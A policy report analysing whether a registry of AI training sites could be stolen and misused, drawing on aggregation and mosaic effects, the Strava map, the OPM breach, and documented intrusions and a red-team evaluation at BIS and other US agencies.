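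Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November the EIA proposed an annual survey of every American data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality. Its pilot surveys, which EIA (2026) announced in March, asked companies about energy sources, site characteristics and servers. If the full survey asks similar questions, by the end of 2027 the agency will hold some of the information a compute registry would contain, for far more sites than BIS planned to cover. The public would learn little about any one site, but a spy who had already broken into the EIA would gain less from a compute registry.

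Data centres in the EU already report figures such as energy efficiency and water use, but a confidentiality clause protects the figures for individual sites. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that the clause entered the law after Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope asked for it. Pollet (2026) reported in May, in *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*, that members of the European Parliament wanted the Commission to drop the clause. If they succeed, the figures for individual sites will be public and there will be no reason to steal them.

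### What a complete collection adds

Even if every entry in a registry were public somewhere, a thief could still gain from having them all in one place. This effect is called aggregation. Many harmless records become more sensitive when they are held in one collection, even without being combined with any outside source.

A compiled registry is useful to attackers partly because it saves them labour. Suppose an analyst needs two days to find and measure one site. The 100 sites in the invented registry would take 200 working days, which an intelligence agency can easily spare but a small criminal group probably can't. Epoch AI has reduced this advantage by doing much of the work and publishing the results for free.

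A complete list is harder to reproduce from public sources. An analyst who has found 60 sites doesn't know whether another ten or another hundred remain. A thief with the whole registry knows there are 100 sites and can therefore stop searching, rank them and work out each operator's share. American secrecy rules address this problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

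### Combining the registry with outside sources

The mosaic effect, by contrast, means combining a dataset with outside sources to learn something hidden. It can expose sensitive information even after the custodian has removed the sensitive fields. The three examples below use the invented registry, and each requires a different kind of outside knowledge.

Linking records can identify sites even after a custodian has deleted names and addresses, if other details remain. Suppose a thief steals such a copy, in which Quarry Road appears only as one of 12 northern sites, with 160 megawatts and a run starting on 1 March. From satellite images, the thief has estimated Quarry Road at 150 megawatts, so the true figure is probably between 107 and 210. If the other 11 records are all below 100 megawatts, only one fits, and the thief can attach the planned run to an address. The match could be wrong,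 because one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. With exact figures from a law like S.5054, the thief could match nearly every site with confidence.

Someone can work out how many chips an operator has by subtracting one published total from another, without stealing anything. Suppose the government announces that the country's 15 operators have 5,000,000 chips, and a different ministry reports that the 14 in a voluntary safety scheme have 4,820,000. Each total covers so many companies that it seems harmless. But the scheme's membership is public, so anyone can identify the missing operator and calculate that it has 180,000 chips. Neither ministry made a mistake on its own, and to prevent the leak, one would have had to check what the other had published.

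Comparing snapshots reveals a build-up. Suppose the government publishes only regional totals, and the northern total rises from 400,000 chips to 430,000, then to 460,000, where it stays for a quarter. Satellite images from those months show new cooling equipment at Quarry Road and no construction at the other northern sites. An observer would conclude that Quarry Road gained about 60,000 chips in six months and is now full, which suggests that a large run may start soon. The conclusion would be wrong if another operator had been replacing old chips inside an existing building, which might not be visible from above. Epoch AI's record of Horinger shows a similar build-up from images alone, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 that August.

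### The Strava heat map and the limits of mosaic claims

The best-known real case is a world map of users' activity published in November 2017 by Strava, a company whose app records runs and bicycle rides. The map was based on about a billion outings, with names removed and activities that users had marked as private left out. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. Thousands of users' routes blend together in a city, but in a desert with few other Strava users, the bright loops came mostly from foreign soldiers exercising. Anyone who knew where the wars were could interpret them.

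Aggregation and the mosaic effect both contributed to the exposure. One soldier's run reveals little, but hundreds of runs traced a base's perimeter and the roads people used inside it. Linking the lines on the map to satellite images and news reports then showed what the place was. Many of the bases were already known, so the map mainly added information about how people moved around them. The Pentagon responded in August 2018 by banning location-tracking features on devices in operational areas. The public record documents the exposure but no attack that relied on the map. The lesson for a compute registry is that data on sparse areas reveals the most, because a regional total doesn't conceal a cluster that is the only large one in its region.

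The Strava example is persuasive because anyone could check it by opening the map. Most mosaic claims are harder to test. David Pozen, an American legal scholar, traced their use in freedom-of-information cases in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). In these cases, an agency refuses to release a harmless-looking document, arguing that an adversary might combine it with other information. A judge can't know what else the adversary has, so the claim is almost impossible to disprove and could justify withholding nearly anything. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government used this argument to keep secret the names of people it had detained, and a federal appeals court accepted it. Pozen considers the theory basically valid but wants judges to examine such claims much more closely.

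A critic who warns that a compute registry's data could reveal secrets "in combination with other sources" should name the other source, the fields involved and what the combination would reveal, as the three examples above do. But Strava's own staff evidently did not foresee what Ruser noticed, so a custodian who guards only against inferences that someone has already described will miss some. A sensible compromise would be to pay outside analysts to try to extract secrets from a draft release before publication. Any they found would show that the draft was unsafe, though finding none wouldn't prove it safe.

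### Marginal value, field by field

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements. The strong state has its own satellites, spies and hackers. The weaker attacker, perhaps a criminal gang or an armed group, relies on free or cheap public sources.

| Field | Value to a strong state | Value to a weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Low, but medium where ownership is hidden | Low to medium |
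| Address of a large site | Very low | Low |
| Address of a small or disguised site | Medium | High |
| Chip model and count, and peak speed | Medium | Low |
| Power | Low | Low to medium |
| Planned runs | High | Medium |
| Security measures | Medium to high | High |
| Completeness of the list | Medium | Low |

Chip counts matter more to the strong state than to an armed group, because the state can use the difference between 57,000 and 112,000 chips to estimate what a rival can train. An armed group choosing a building to attack only needs to know that the building is large. Iran's list of "enemy technology infrastructure" suggests that even a state may choose targets with less information than that. Under a law like S.5054, the power figure would be worth almost nothing to either attacker, and the chip count would be worth little more than knowing which chip is used.

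None of the disclosure laws described above would make planned runs or security measures public, so both would stay valuable to an attacker. The claim that a registry would reveal little new is therefore wrong about these two fields, though it is mostly right about the hardware at large sites and weaker for small ones. Knowing a site's security measures may help a weaker attacker more than a strong state, which has other ways to find out who maintains the servers at Quarry Road. A weaker attacker is less likely to break into a government network, but it could still get the file if whoever did break in sold it or posted it online.

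## The 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management

The main example in Villasenor's Brookings article of a government failing to protect a database is a theft that officials discovered in 2015. Hackers had copied the records of about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. The article covers the case in two sentences and does not discuss how similar records on civil servants are to records on data centres.

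The House Oversight Committee investigated the breach for a year. In September 2016 its Republican majority published a 241-page staff report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The Democratic minority replied the same day with a memo, which House Oversight Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) summarises. The two parties disagreed about whom to blame but largely agreed on how the intruders got in.

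### What the agency held, and why in one place

OPM investigated the backgrounds of people seeking a security clearance or a position of trust in most of the government. An applicant for a clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a 127-page questionnaire that covers relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. Investigators then add what neighbours and former employers tell them.

The files were in one place because one agency did this work for nearly everyone and kept adding to its records. At a June 2015 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, said that the records spanned an employee's whole career. Some of the systems dated back to 1985. A second database, which OPM kept in an Interior Department data centre, held ordinary personnel records such as job assignments and training. Agencies that held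 their own personnel files still sent OPM their employees' service histories, so the theft could affect their staff too.

According to the final counts in OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the intruders took personnel data on 4.2 million current and former employees, and background investigation records containing the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly their spouses or partners. About 5.6 million of the records included fingerprints, up from the 1.1 million reported in OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* in July 2015. The FAQs also state that 3.6 million people were affected by both thefts, which makes 22.1 million in all.

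### The intrusion

Investigators found traces of intruders in OPM's network from as early as July 2012, but OPM learned of them only on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's computer emergency team, passed on a third party's warning that data was leaving the network. OPM watched the intruders for a while instead of shutting them out at once, hoping to learn what they wanted.

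During those weeks the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness quoted in the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) said that the documents would show an attacker how the systems fitted together, and that some might contain account names, machine names or network addresses. The intruder then installed software that records keystrokes on several database administrators' computers. This prompted OPM to expel the intruder on 27 May 2014, in an operation it called "Big Bang".

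OPM did not know there was a second intruder. On 7 May someone had logged in with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks for OPM, and installed malware that created a back door into the network. Big Bang did not remove this back door. Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, quotes the majority report as saying that gaps in OPM's defences kept the second intruder hidden.

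In June 2014 the second intruder opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user control one computer from another, and reached servers that supported background investigations. By 23 June, according to Dark Reading, the intruder was in the mainframe that stored the investigation files. The intruder copied the files in July and August, then moved through the network to the Interior Department's data centre in December and took the personnel records. The intruder took the fingerprints around 26 March 2015.

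The majority's staff thought the two intrusions were probably connected. According to SecurityWeek, they suspected that the second intruder had used the manuals stolen by the first. OPM had played down the danger when the press reported the first intrusion in July 2014, saying that no personal information had left its network. The second intruder was copying the background files that same summer.

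On 15 April 2015, an OPM security contractor flagged traffic to the domain opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered it under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name in the comics. This was 343 days after the login with KeyPoint's credentials. The security company CyTech later said it had found the breach while demonstrating its product at OPM. But House Oversight Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) dates OPM's own discovery to five or six days before that demonstration.

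Homeland Security's EINSTEIN system, which monitors traffic in and out of federal networks, had not raised an alarm. The versions in use at OPM could detect only threats whose details were already in the system. Once OPM supplied details of the malware, EINSTEIN helped find the intrusion at the Interior Department.

### Missing controls and earlier warnings

OPM's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had criticised the agency's computer security every year since 2007. Some of these criticisms are more relevant to the theft than others.

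| Weakness | When auditors raised it | Bearing on the theft |
|---|---|---|
| A password alone was enough for remote login | November 2014, if not before | Direct: a second check at login would probably have stopped the intruder on 7 May 2014 |
| No complete list of servers and databases | November 2014 and again in 2015 | Made an intruder harder to find |
| Major systems without a valid security authorization | 2010, 2011 and 2014 | Indirect: nobody had recently checked how secure they were |
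| No central control over security | Every year from 2007 to 2013 | Indirect: the staff responsible often had no computing background |

Two-factor authentication, which requires a card or similar device as well as a password, would have mattered more than any other control. Government rules had long required it. The majority's staff concluded that it would have ended the intruder's access, and the *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reaches the same conclusion. But OPM would have had to introduce it early. OPM added it for remote logins in early 2015, and the intruder still took the fingerprints in late March, perhaps because someone with a back door no longer needs to log in.

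Every three years, OPM was supposed to renew each system's security authorization, a formal finding that the system meets federal standards. The inspector general's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) found eleven major systems operating without one. That November, the inspector general's office recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting such systems down. She declined, citing the agency's other responsibilities. The intruder had already taken the background files but not the personnel records or the fingerprints, so a shutdown might have protected those if they were on the systems without an authorization.

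Michael Esser, who ran the audits, told the hearing that OPM's long record of failures had ultimately led to the breaches. When asked whether any particular omission had caused this one, Esser said he did not know enough about it to answer. The Democrats put more of the blame on weak security requirements for contractors, since the intruder had come in with a contractor's credentials. They also pointed out that no one in the intelligence agencies had noticed the intruder, and that OPM had detected the intruder with tools Seymour had installed.

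OPM was slow to make repairs. The next year's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, by the OPM Office of the Inspector General, found up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization and still no complete inventory. OPM reported in June 2016 that all its users had two-factor login, but this does little to stop people the agency has given access. In August 2025, House Oversight Democrats (2025) alleged that staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had sent software packages from inside OPM to addresses outside the government. Such packages can contain the keys to government databases.

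### The dispute over encryption

Members of both parties were angriest that OPM had not encrypted the Social Security numbers. Archuleta replied that some of the networks were too old for encryption, and that an intruder with the right credentials could often decrypt the data anyway. Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, told the committee that "encryption in this instance would not have protected this data".

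Ozment was right about ordinary database encryption, in which the system automatically decrypts a record for any user with permission to read it. An intruder with that user's password can read the same records. This kind of encryption mainly protects against a thief who copies the stored files without logging in.

A system's design determines how much one stolen password exposes. An investigator with 30 open cases needs only 30 files. If OPM had encrypted each file with its own key and released the keys case by case, the KeyPoint login would have opened only a handful of files. The intruder later gained higher privileges, so OPM would also have had to keep the keys out of reach of its own database administrators. Its older systems probably could not have done this, since Seymour said that some might not accept encryption tools at all. Taking old files offline would have been cheaper, and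 nobody in 2014 needed instant access to the file of someone who had applied in 2001 and never taken the job.

### What happened to the data

According to The Japan Times (2015), US officials named China as the leading suspect, and China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the accusation as "absurd logic". The majority report attributes the first intrusion to a hacking group called Axiom and the second to one called Deep Panda. Federal News Network explains that the attribution is based on the malware and on similarities to earlier attacks. This is reasonable evidence, though attackers can copy one another's tools.

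How the thief used the files is much less clear. In July 2015, three months after the discovery, OPM said it had no sign of misuse. This was weak reassurance, because little time had passed and a spy agency would try to leave no sign.

The most specific report is a Washington Post story of September 2015, cited by Krebs on Security, that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the American embassy in Beijing because of the breach. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an officer posing as a State Department employee might have no file at OPM. Anyone with the stolen records could look for possible CIA officers by checking which embassy staff were missing from them, an example of the mosaic effect. The withdrawal shows that the CIA feared such a comparison, but does not prove that China made one.

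Foreign Policy reported in December 2020 that Chinese intelligence had been identifying undercover CIA officers as they arrived in Africa and Europe. Former officials told the magazine that they suspected China of matching stolen personnel records with stolen travel and health data. They had noticed the pattern from about 2013, before the background files were stolen, so the OPM theft cannot explain the earliest cases, though it could have made later identifications easier.

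Krebs also raises the possibility that the intruders changed records, for instance to give an accomplice a security clearance. No public evidence suggests that they did, but OPM's logs were too poor to rule out much. According to the headline of Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), "We Will Never Know What They Took".

### How far the analogy with a compute registry holds

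The table compares the OPM files with the invented registry.

| | OPM's background files | Invented compute registry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 21.5 million people | 100 sites |
| Useful life | Decades | Weeks for planned runs, years for addresses |
| What a victim can change | Very little | Contractors, procedures and dates, but not the location |
| Who needs access | Contractors' investigators, staff across the government, and applicants filing online | Perhaps a few dozen officials, plus 15 operators filing reports |
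| Main value to a rival state | Finding, recruiting or exposing people with access to secrets | Estimating AI capacity, choosing targets and timing a theft |

The difference in size helps both thieves and defenders. The intruder at OPM copied the background files over weeks, and a defender can look for large flows of outgoing data. A registry of a hundred rows would fit in an email attachment or a few photographs of a screen, so a thief could take it almost unnoticed. But a custodian can also keep a registry that small on one computer with no network connection, which OPM could not have done with files that investigators all over the country were using.

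Most of a registry would lose its value sooner than the OPM data, because a planned run is soon over. The OPM data includes fingerprints, which last for life, and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, says in the ODNI case study that the data will stay useful to China until the people in it "age off". The short life of registry data protects operators only if the custodian detects a break-in much faster than OPM did. Someone who spent 343 days inside a registry with quarterly filings would see three or four rounds of reports, each with new plans. The 90-day run at Quarry Road could start and finish before anyone noticed the intruder.

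Operators could also do more about a theft than OPM's victims could. The government offered those victims credit monitoring and identity theft insurance, which help against fraud but do nothing for someone whose debts or foreign relatives are now in a spy agency's files. A registry's custodian could telephone 15 operators in an afternoon, and they could replace a maintenance contractor or postpone a training run, though they could not move a 160-megawatt building. They would also depend on prompt and honest warnings, which OPM did not give in 2014.

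The analogy between OPM and a compute registry is weakest on access. The second intruder got in because OPM had to let contractors' employees log in from outside, and OPM would not turn its systems off because too much other work depended on them. Hardly anyone would need to log in to a small registry remotely, and a custodian who suspected a break-in could disconnect it for a month with little harm. That advantage depends on the registry's design. Under the 2024 BIS proposal, companies would have emailed their notices, leaving copies in ordinary mail systems. A chip-level registry that recorded every resale would need accounts for many sellers, which would create much the same problem OPM had.

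A rival state would have good reason to try to steal either the OPM files or a compute registry, but the OPM files contained more that it could not get elsewhere. OPM played down the value of the details about applicants' relatives, saying in its FAQ that they were often available in online directories, but it overlooked what the combined records reveal. A directory does not show that someone's brother-in-law holds a clearance. Nobody could have assembled the medical and financial histories from public sources, whereas analysts can already use satellite images to estimate the hardware at most large AI sites.

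The manuals that the first intruder took are probably the closest parallel to a compute registry. They contained no personal data, and OPM at first treated their loss as minor, but they described the systems that held what the attackers wanted. The registry's entries on security measures would similarly describe the networks of 15 AI companies at once. On this point, the OPM case supports Villasenor's objection more directly than the article does. Any military clusters that the law exempts from registration would be missing from the registry, as the CIA's files were from OPM's records.

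OPM was also unusually bad at protecting data, which limits what the case can show about other agencies. Budget figures in the House Oversight Committee's report show that it spent $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2014 fiscal year, or about 32 cents for each person in the stolen data. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, spent $213 million, although it had far larger networks to protect. Money alone does not prevent breaches, however. Jason Chaffetz, the committee's chairman, opened the June 2015 hearing by noting that the State Department, the Internal Revenue Service, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the White House had all suffered breaches within the past year.

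## Intrusions into industrial registers and the US export control bureau

Some federal databases resemble a compute registry more closely than OPM's records on people do, because they list industrial sites or hold companies' confidential plans. Outsiders have gained access to several of them, and the clearest examples are databases of dams and chemical plants. BIS, which would have held the American compute records, has also had intruders, and in 2025 government testers described in detail how they had copied data out of its networks unnoticed.

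### The National Inventory of Dams, 2013

The US Army Corps of Engineers keeps the National Inventory of Dams, which in 2013 covered about 8,100 major dams and ranked them by how many people would die if each one failed. In May of that year The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported that someone had got into the part of the inventory closed to the public. Two accounts of how it happened have circulated since.

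A Corps spokesman, Pete Pierce, said that access to the inventory's sensitive fields "was given to an unauthorized individual" in January 2013, and that the Corps revoked it after learning that the person was not entitled to it. Unnamed officials "familiar with intelligence reports" told the Free Beacon that a user believed to be from China had hacked the database. Pierce confirmed neither the hacking nor the link to China. The headline of Nextgov's *Ultimate fear* stated as fact that China had breached the database to plan a cyberattack, although the article cited only the unnamed officials. Infosecurity Magazine's *US National Inventory of Dams Database Breached* was more cautious, pointing out the Free Beacon's political slant but accepting that the intrusion had happened.

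If Pierce's wording is accurate, someone at the Corps approved an account or passed on a login without checking who would use it, so nobody needed to break in. Any registry could fail this way, however good its software. The Corps responded by reviewing who could use the database and announcing on its website that users' usernames and passwords had changed, according to SecurityWeek's *Military Database of U.S. Dams Compromised by Attackers*.

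The restricted fields that Nextgov listed in a later article were the nearest town, its distance from the dam, and the hazard downstream if the dam failed. That list is less alarming than the description in press reports, which called the data the vulnerabilities of every major American dam. Anyone can find the first two fields on a map. The hazard rating takes some engineering to work out, but the Corps has since opened much of the inventory to the public, which suggests that it no longer thinks the data would help an attacker much.

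### The chemical security database, 2024

The Chemical Security Assessment Tool held more dangerous material. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used it to run a programme against terrorism at chemical plants. In its letter to the companies affected, CISA (2024) listed what an intruder might have seen:

- surveys of each site's hazardous chemicals and how it stored them
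- assessments of each site's security weaknesses
- site security plans, covering measures already in place and those still to come
- personal details of staff and visitors whom the government had checked for links to terrorism
- names and business contact details of the people who filed the reports

The assessments and plans closely match the security entries in the invented compute registry. They describe each site's alarms, barriers and computer defences, and the gaps each company had found in these protections, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

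The intruder got in through a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti. CISA knew that the device's software had flaws Ivanti had not yet fixed. On 19 January 2024 it had ordered every federal civilian agency to protect its Ivanti devices, and it says it quickly followed its own order. Four days after the order, the intruder attacked the chemical database and installed a web shell, a small program for running commands on a machine through a web page, then used it several times over two days. CISA learned of the problem on 25 and 26 January from an outside researcher and one of its suppliers, and took the system offline.

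In a letter dated 20 June, CISA said the investigation had found no evidence that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or copied data out of the network. It added that the data was encrypted and that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had".

Homeland Security had been less confident in an April notice to Congress, which Senator Chuck Grassley later published with a letter to the agency (Grassley (2025)). The system was so old that investigators had a limited view of what had happened inside it, and CISA could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". Investigators had also found copies of the encryption keys stored in the same system, though CISA believed that the system's design hid them from the intruder. The investigation was still running in April and had finished by June, so later work may have settled these doubts. But the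 June letter mentioned neither the limited view nor the copied keys, and Grassley was still asking for the forensic results in March 2025.

The encryption probably helped, because this intruder, unlike the one at OPM, controlled only a device at the edge of the network and, as far as anyone knows, never had a user's access rights inside the network.

In its notice to Congress, Homeland Security said that much of the information in the database "may be publicly available" from other sources, excepting only the personal details of 506,191 people. Defenders of a compute registry make the same argument. It is reasonable for a plant's location and perhaps for its main chemicals, but hard to accept for the security plans, which the law protected as sensitive information and which could not be photographed by satellite.

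Two problems with how CISA notified those affected would matter for a compute registry. CISA wrote to the companies 146 days after it found the intruder, longer than Operator A's entire planned run at Quarry Road. It had also never been authorised to collect contact details for the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the chemical companies to pass on the warning voluntarily.

The government no longer needed much of this data. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023. When the intrusion came six months later, CISA could no longer require chemical companies to file reports, but it still had 16 years of them on a server.

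### The 2006 intrusion at BIS

BIS decides which American goods with military uses can go to which countries, so its files have long interested foreign governments. On the morning of 13 July 2006, its deputy under secretary could not log in. The account had locked after three failed attempts, and technicians found that overnight attempts to access it had come from another BIS computer.

David Jarrell, who managed infrastructure protection at the Commerce Department, described the search that followed to a House subcommittee (Jarrell (2007), in *Statement for the Record*). Technicians found three infected computers on the first day. By 24 July they knew of ten, and by 18 August they knew of 33, one of them outside BIS. The attackers had used software flaws that had no fix. The technicians disconnected one machine while it was preparing files to send out.

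BIS staff searched eight months of firewall records but never learned when the attackers first got in. Jarrell said that BIS had no evidence that data was lost. The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, objected that this proved little, because copying a file leaves the original in place. *Cyber Insecurity* (2009), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, records his remarks.

The repairs extended far beyond 33 computers. Sipress reported in The Washington Post (*Computer System Under Attack*, 2006) that Commerce officials had decided they could not salvage BIS's existing machines, and planned to replace hundreds of workstations and build a new system with clean hardware and software. From 1 September BIS blocked internet access at employees' desks and set up a few separate computers for going online. Mark Foulon, the acting head of BIS, told staff that "Internet access in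 itself is a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate". The measure worked as a barrier but made it harder for BIS to deal with other agencies and with companies applying for export licences.

Officials traced the attack to websites registered with Chinese internet providers. Sipress quotes one official as saying that the sites "were owned by the Chinese", without naming anyone in China. Jarrell told the subcommittee that the department could not be certain where the attack had come from.

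### Stolen keys at Commerce and the Treasury

In July 2023 the Commerce Department disclosed that hackers based in China had read email in its accounts, including that of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. They also read email in BIS accounts. The hackers had obtained a signing key belonging to Microsoft, which hosted the mail, and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated the case, found that the intrusion had begun in May and reached 22 organisations. State Department staff noticed it in June in detailed activity records that the department paid extra for.

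The Treasury had a similar breach at the end of 2024. Hackers stole a key from BeyondTrust, whose software let the Treasury's technicians fix employees' computers remotely, and used it to get into workstations and read unclassified documents. The Treasury learned of the breach from BeyondTrust on 8 December. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, and China denied involvement. According to press reports, the targets included the office that administers economic sanctions. Like BIS, that office has working files that show which foreign companies the government is investigating. A company that learned it was about to be restricted could move its money or goods first.

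In both cases the attackers got in through a supplier, and better password practices by the agencies' own users would not have stopped them. The custodian of a compute registry can choose not to use hosted email or remote support software for the registry, but if it does use them, the registry's security depends on how well the supplier protects its own keys.

### What the inspector general's testers did inside BIS

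The fullest evidence on how well BIS protects the data it holds comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), an evaluation that ran from May 2024 to April 2025. The office's testers worked under "assumed compromise", meaning they started inside the network, like a hacker who had already broken in or a malicious employee. A few trusted officials knew about the exercise, but the security staff were expected to catch the testers as they would anyone else.

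The testers attacked three networks, which the public version calls A, B and C for security reasons. They installed hidden connections, guessed passwords, moved from one network to another and copied out records they had made up for the test.

On Network A, BIS detected nothing, even when the testers tried to set off its alarms. None of the machines they examined there had endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for suspicious behaviour. BIS's security plan listed this software as provided by the department, but nobody was providing it. BIS had last checked the entry in 2022.

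Networks B and C did have the software, and BIS found the testers there about nine days after the attack began. That figure makes BIS's detection look better than it was, because the testers had deliberately done something conspicuous that they expected to trigger an alert. They might otherwise have gone undetected for much longer, since BIS had chosen not to adopt "threat hunting", in which staff search for intruders without waiting for an alarm.

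BIS responded to the alarm but did not get the testers out of its networks. It disabled one user's account but left the same user's administrator account working. It blocked an internet address on Network B but not on A or C. When it shut down every administrator account it thought the testers were using, their existing connection stayed open. The testers then called the BIS helpdesk, which gave them a new administrator password without checking who they were.

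They took more than 100,000 fictitious records out of the three networks, sending some by email. The records included invented Social Security and passport numbers, which are among the easiest data for software to recognise in outgoing traffic. BIS had no such software and discovered the loss only four days later, while reviewing the incident. A compute registry would be a far smaller file with no standard number format to search for, so even good filters could miss it.

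Three of the other findings bear directly on how BIS would look after companies' reports:

| Finding | Why it matters for a registry |
|---|---|
| Network A could connect to B and C, although BIS meant to keep them largely apart | An intruder could enter where nobody was watching and cross to Network B, which held the most sensitive data |
| The system for export licence applications could not limit users to their own cases | One stolen account could open every company's file |
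| Testers guessed the passwords of 847 out of 6,638 accounts, 814 of which still had the helpdesk's original password | Staff had secure login cards, but the old passwords still worked, so an intruder could avoid the cards |

The export licence system is the closest thing the Bureau of Industry and Security has to a compute registry, because companies must tell the bureau what they plan to export and to whom. It has the same weakness as the systems breached at the Office of Personnel Management, where a single login gave access to a large number of records.

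The testers also found about 120 passwords stored in readable files. Three employees had saved login details for a classified system on an unclassified network. Those accounts were inactive or their passwords had expired, and the department judged the risk low.

Some of these problems resemble those of 2006. After that intrusion, BIS separated its export control systems from the rest of its network, and Jarrell told the subcommittee that the department hoped to arrange two-factor login within the year. BIS had both protections by the time of the test, but neither worked as intended. The testers could cross between the networks and use passwords to bypass the login cards. The inspector general's office does not say whether these are the same networks, and BIS could have replaced all of them in 18 years. More likely, BIS adopts reasonable defences and then fails to check that they still work.

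The test was limited because the testers started inside, so their success does not show how hard it is to get in from outside, and because some of the department's own officials were helping them. The 2006 and 2023 intrusions provide some evidence about outside attacks, since real attackers reached BIS data or computers both times. FEDweek, a newsletter for federal employees, notes that inspectors general have reported similar results from simulated attacks on other parts of the Commerce Department and on other agencies, so moving the registry to a different civilian agency would not by itself solve the problem.

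### Whether BIS has fixed the problems

The inspector general's office made 13 recommendations, including installing detection software on Network A, hunting for hidden intruders, blocking the export of sensitive data, closing the routes between networks, turning off old passwords and making the helpdesk verify callers. BIS accepted all 13.

There is little public evidence of what BIS has done since. In a letter of 15 May 2025, before the findings were published, BIS said that it had begun to search for passwords in readable files, generate strong new ones and correct the network settings that the testers had exploited, according to FedScoop. Those steps begin to address a few of the 13 recommendations. It is unclear whether BIS has completed the rest, and an agency can take years to carry out a recommendation it has accepted, as OPM did. The inspector general's office publishes a list of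 reports with unimplemented recommendations twice a year, most recently in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), so Congress could require BIS to close all 13 before giving it any new register to keep.

### Reporting by email

BIS published its proposed reporting rule in September 2024, while the inspector general's evaluation was under way and 14 months after the department had disclosed that Chinese hackers were reading its email. Companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address, which BIS printed in the Federal Register.

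Companies would have sent their detailed answers "in the form and manner" that BIS prescribed, which could have been a secure website, an encrypted file or more email. BIS had not decided and was still asking the public for advice. But it had already written the email address for the notices into the rule, and the notices alone would have disclosed each company's planned training runs.

The notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, so a spy would have known when to look. Someone who could read that one mailbox for a few days each quarter would have learned the country's AI training plans without breaking into the database.

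The arrangement also made it easier to impersonate BIS. Every company that filed a notice would have expected the bureau's questions about its training plans and the security of its model weights, and an attacker could have sent such questions first from an address that looked official. Attackers have often used this method. The State Department intrusion that the House subcommittee examined alongside the one at BIS began when an employee opened a Word file attached to a convincing email. The file appeared to be a congressional speech about the region where the employee worked.

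BIS never received any quarterly notices, but it holds AI companies' answers to its January 2024 survey. Nobody outside the government can tell whether those answers were on one of the three networks the testers entered.

### Why these cases do not give a breach rate

The five real intrusions have one pattern in common that is easy to miss when reading about them separately.

| Case | Way in | Confirmed | Who or what raised the alarm |
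|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 2006 | Unfixed software flaws | 33 infected computers; no evidence found of theft | An official's locked account |
| Dams inventory, 2013 | The Corps gave access to the wrong person | Access to restricted fields | Not made public |
| Commerce email, 2023 | Forged login tokens | Attackers read email | Staff at the State Department |
| Chemical database, 2024 | Flaws in a remote access device | Control of that device; theft neither shown nor ruled out | An outside researcher and a supplier |
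| Treasury, 2024 | A supplier's stolen key | Attackers read unclassified documents | The supplier |

In the four cases where the means of discovery is public, the custodian's staff did not find the intruder by searching for one. The attacker at BIS in 2006 might have stayed for months longer without trying to access a senior official's account three times. This gives some reason to think that other intrusions have gone unnoticed, though nobody can know how many.

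Agencies also keep quiet about some of the intrusions they do find. Langevin told the 2007 hearing that the attacks on Commerce and State were "simply the only attacks that have been made public to this point". Donald Reid, a State Department security official, testified that it was important to handle intrusions quietly, and that his department had done so until a newspaper found out. Although the hearing was about two intrusions, the House Committee on Homeland Security also heard that government bodies, companies and individuals had reported nearly 24,000 incidents to the federal cyber response team in the 2006 fiscal year. Most of the reports came from outside the government, and many of the incidents were minor.

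Successful defences are even less visible. Reid said that the State Department detected about two million suspicious probes of its network and intercepted 5,100 viruses every day, but newspapers do not report the days when all of them fail. Nor does anyone publish a list of the sensitive government databases that have gone 20 years without a break-in. Without a count of those databases, the five cases cannot be used to estimate how often such databases are breached.

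The estimated risk depends heavily on how many comparable databases exist and how many breaches stay secret, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the five cases are all the known breaches of such databases in 20 years. If there were 500 databases, the chance of a known breach would be one in 2,000 per database per year, or about 0.5 per cent over ten years. If there were only 50, and four out of five breaches never became public, the annual chance of a breach would be one in 40, or about 22 per cent over ten years. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but a government might reasonably build the registry under the first and refuse under the second.

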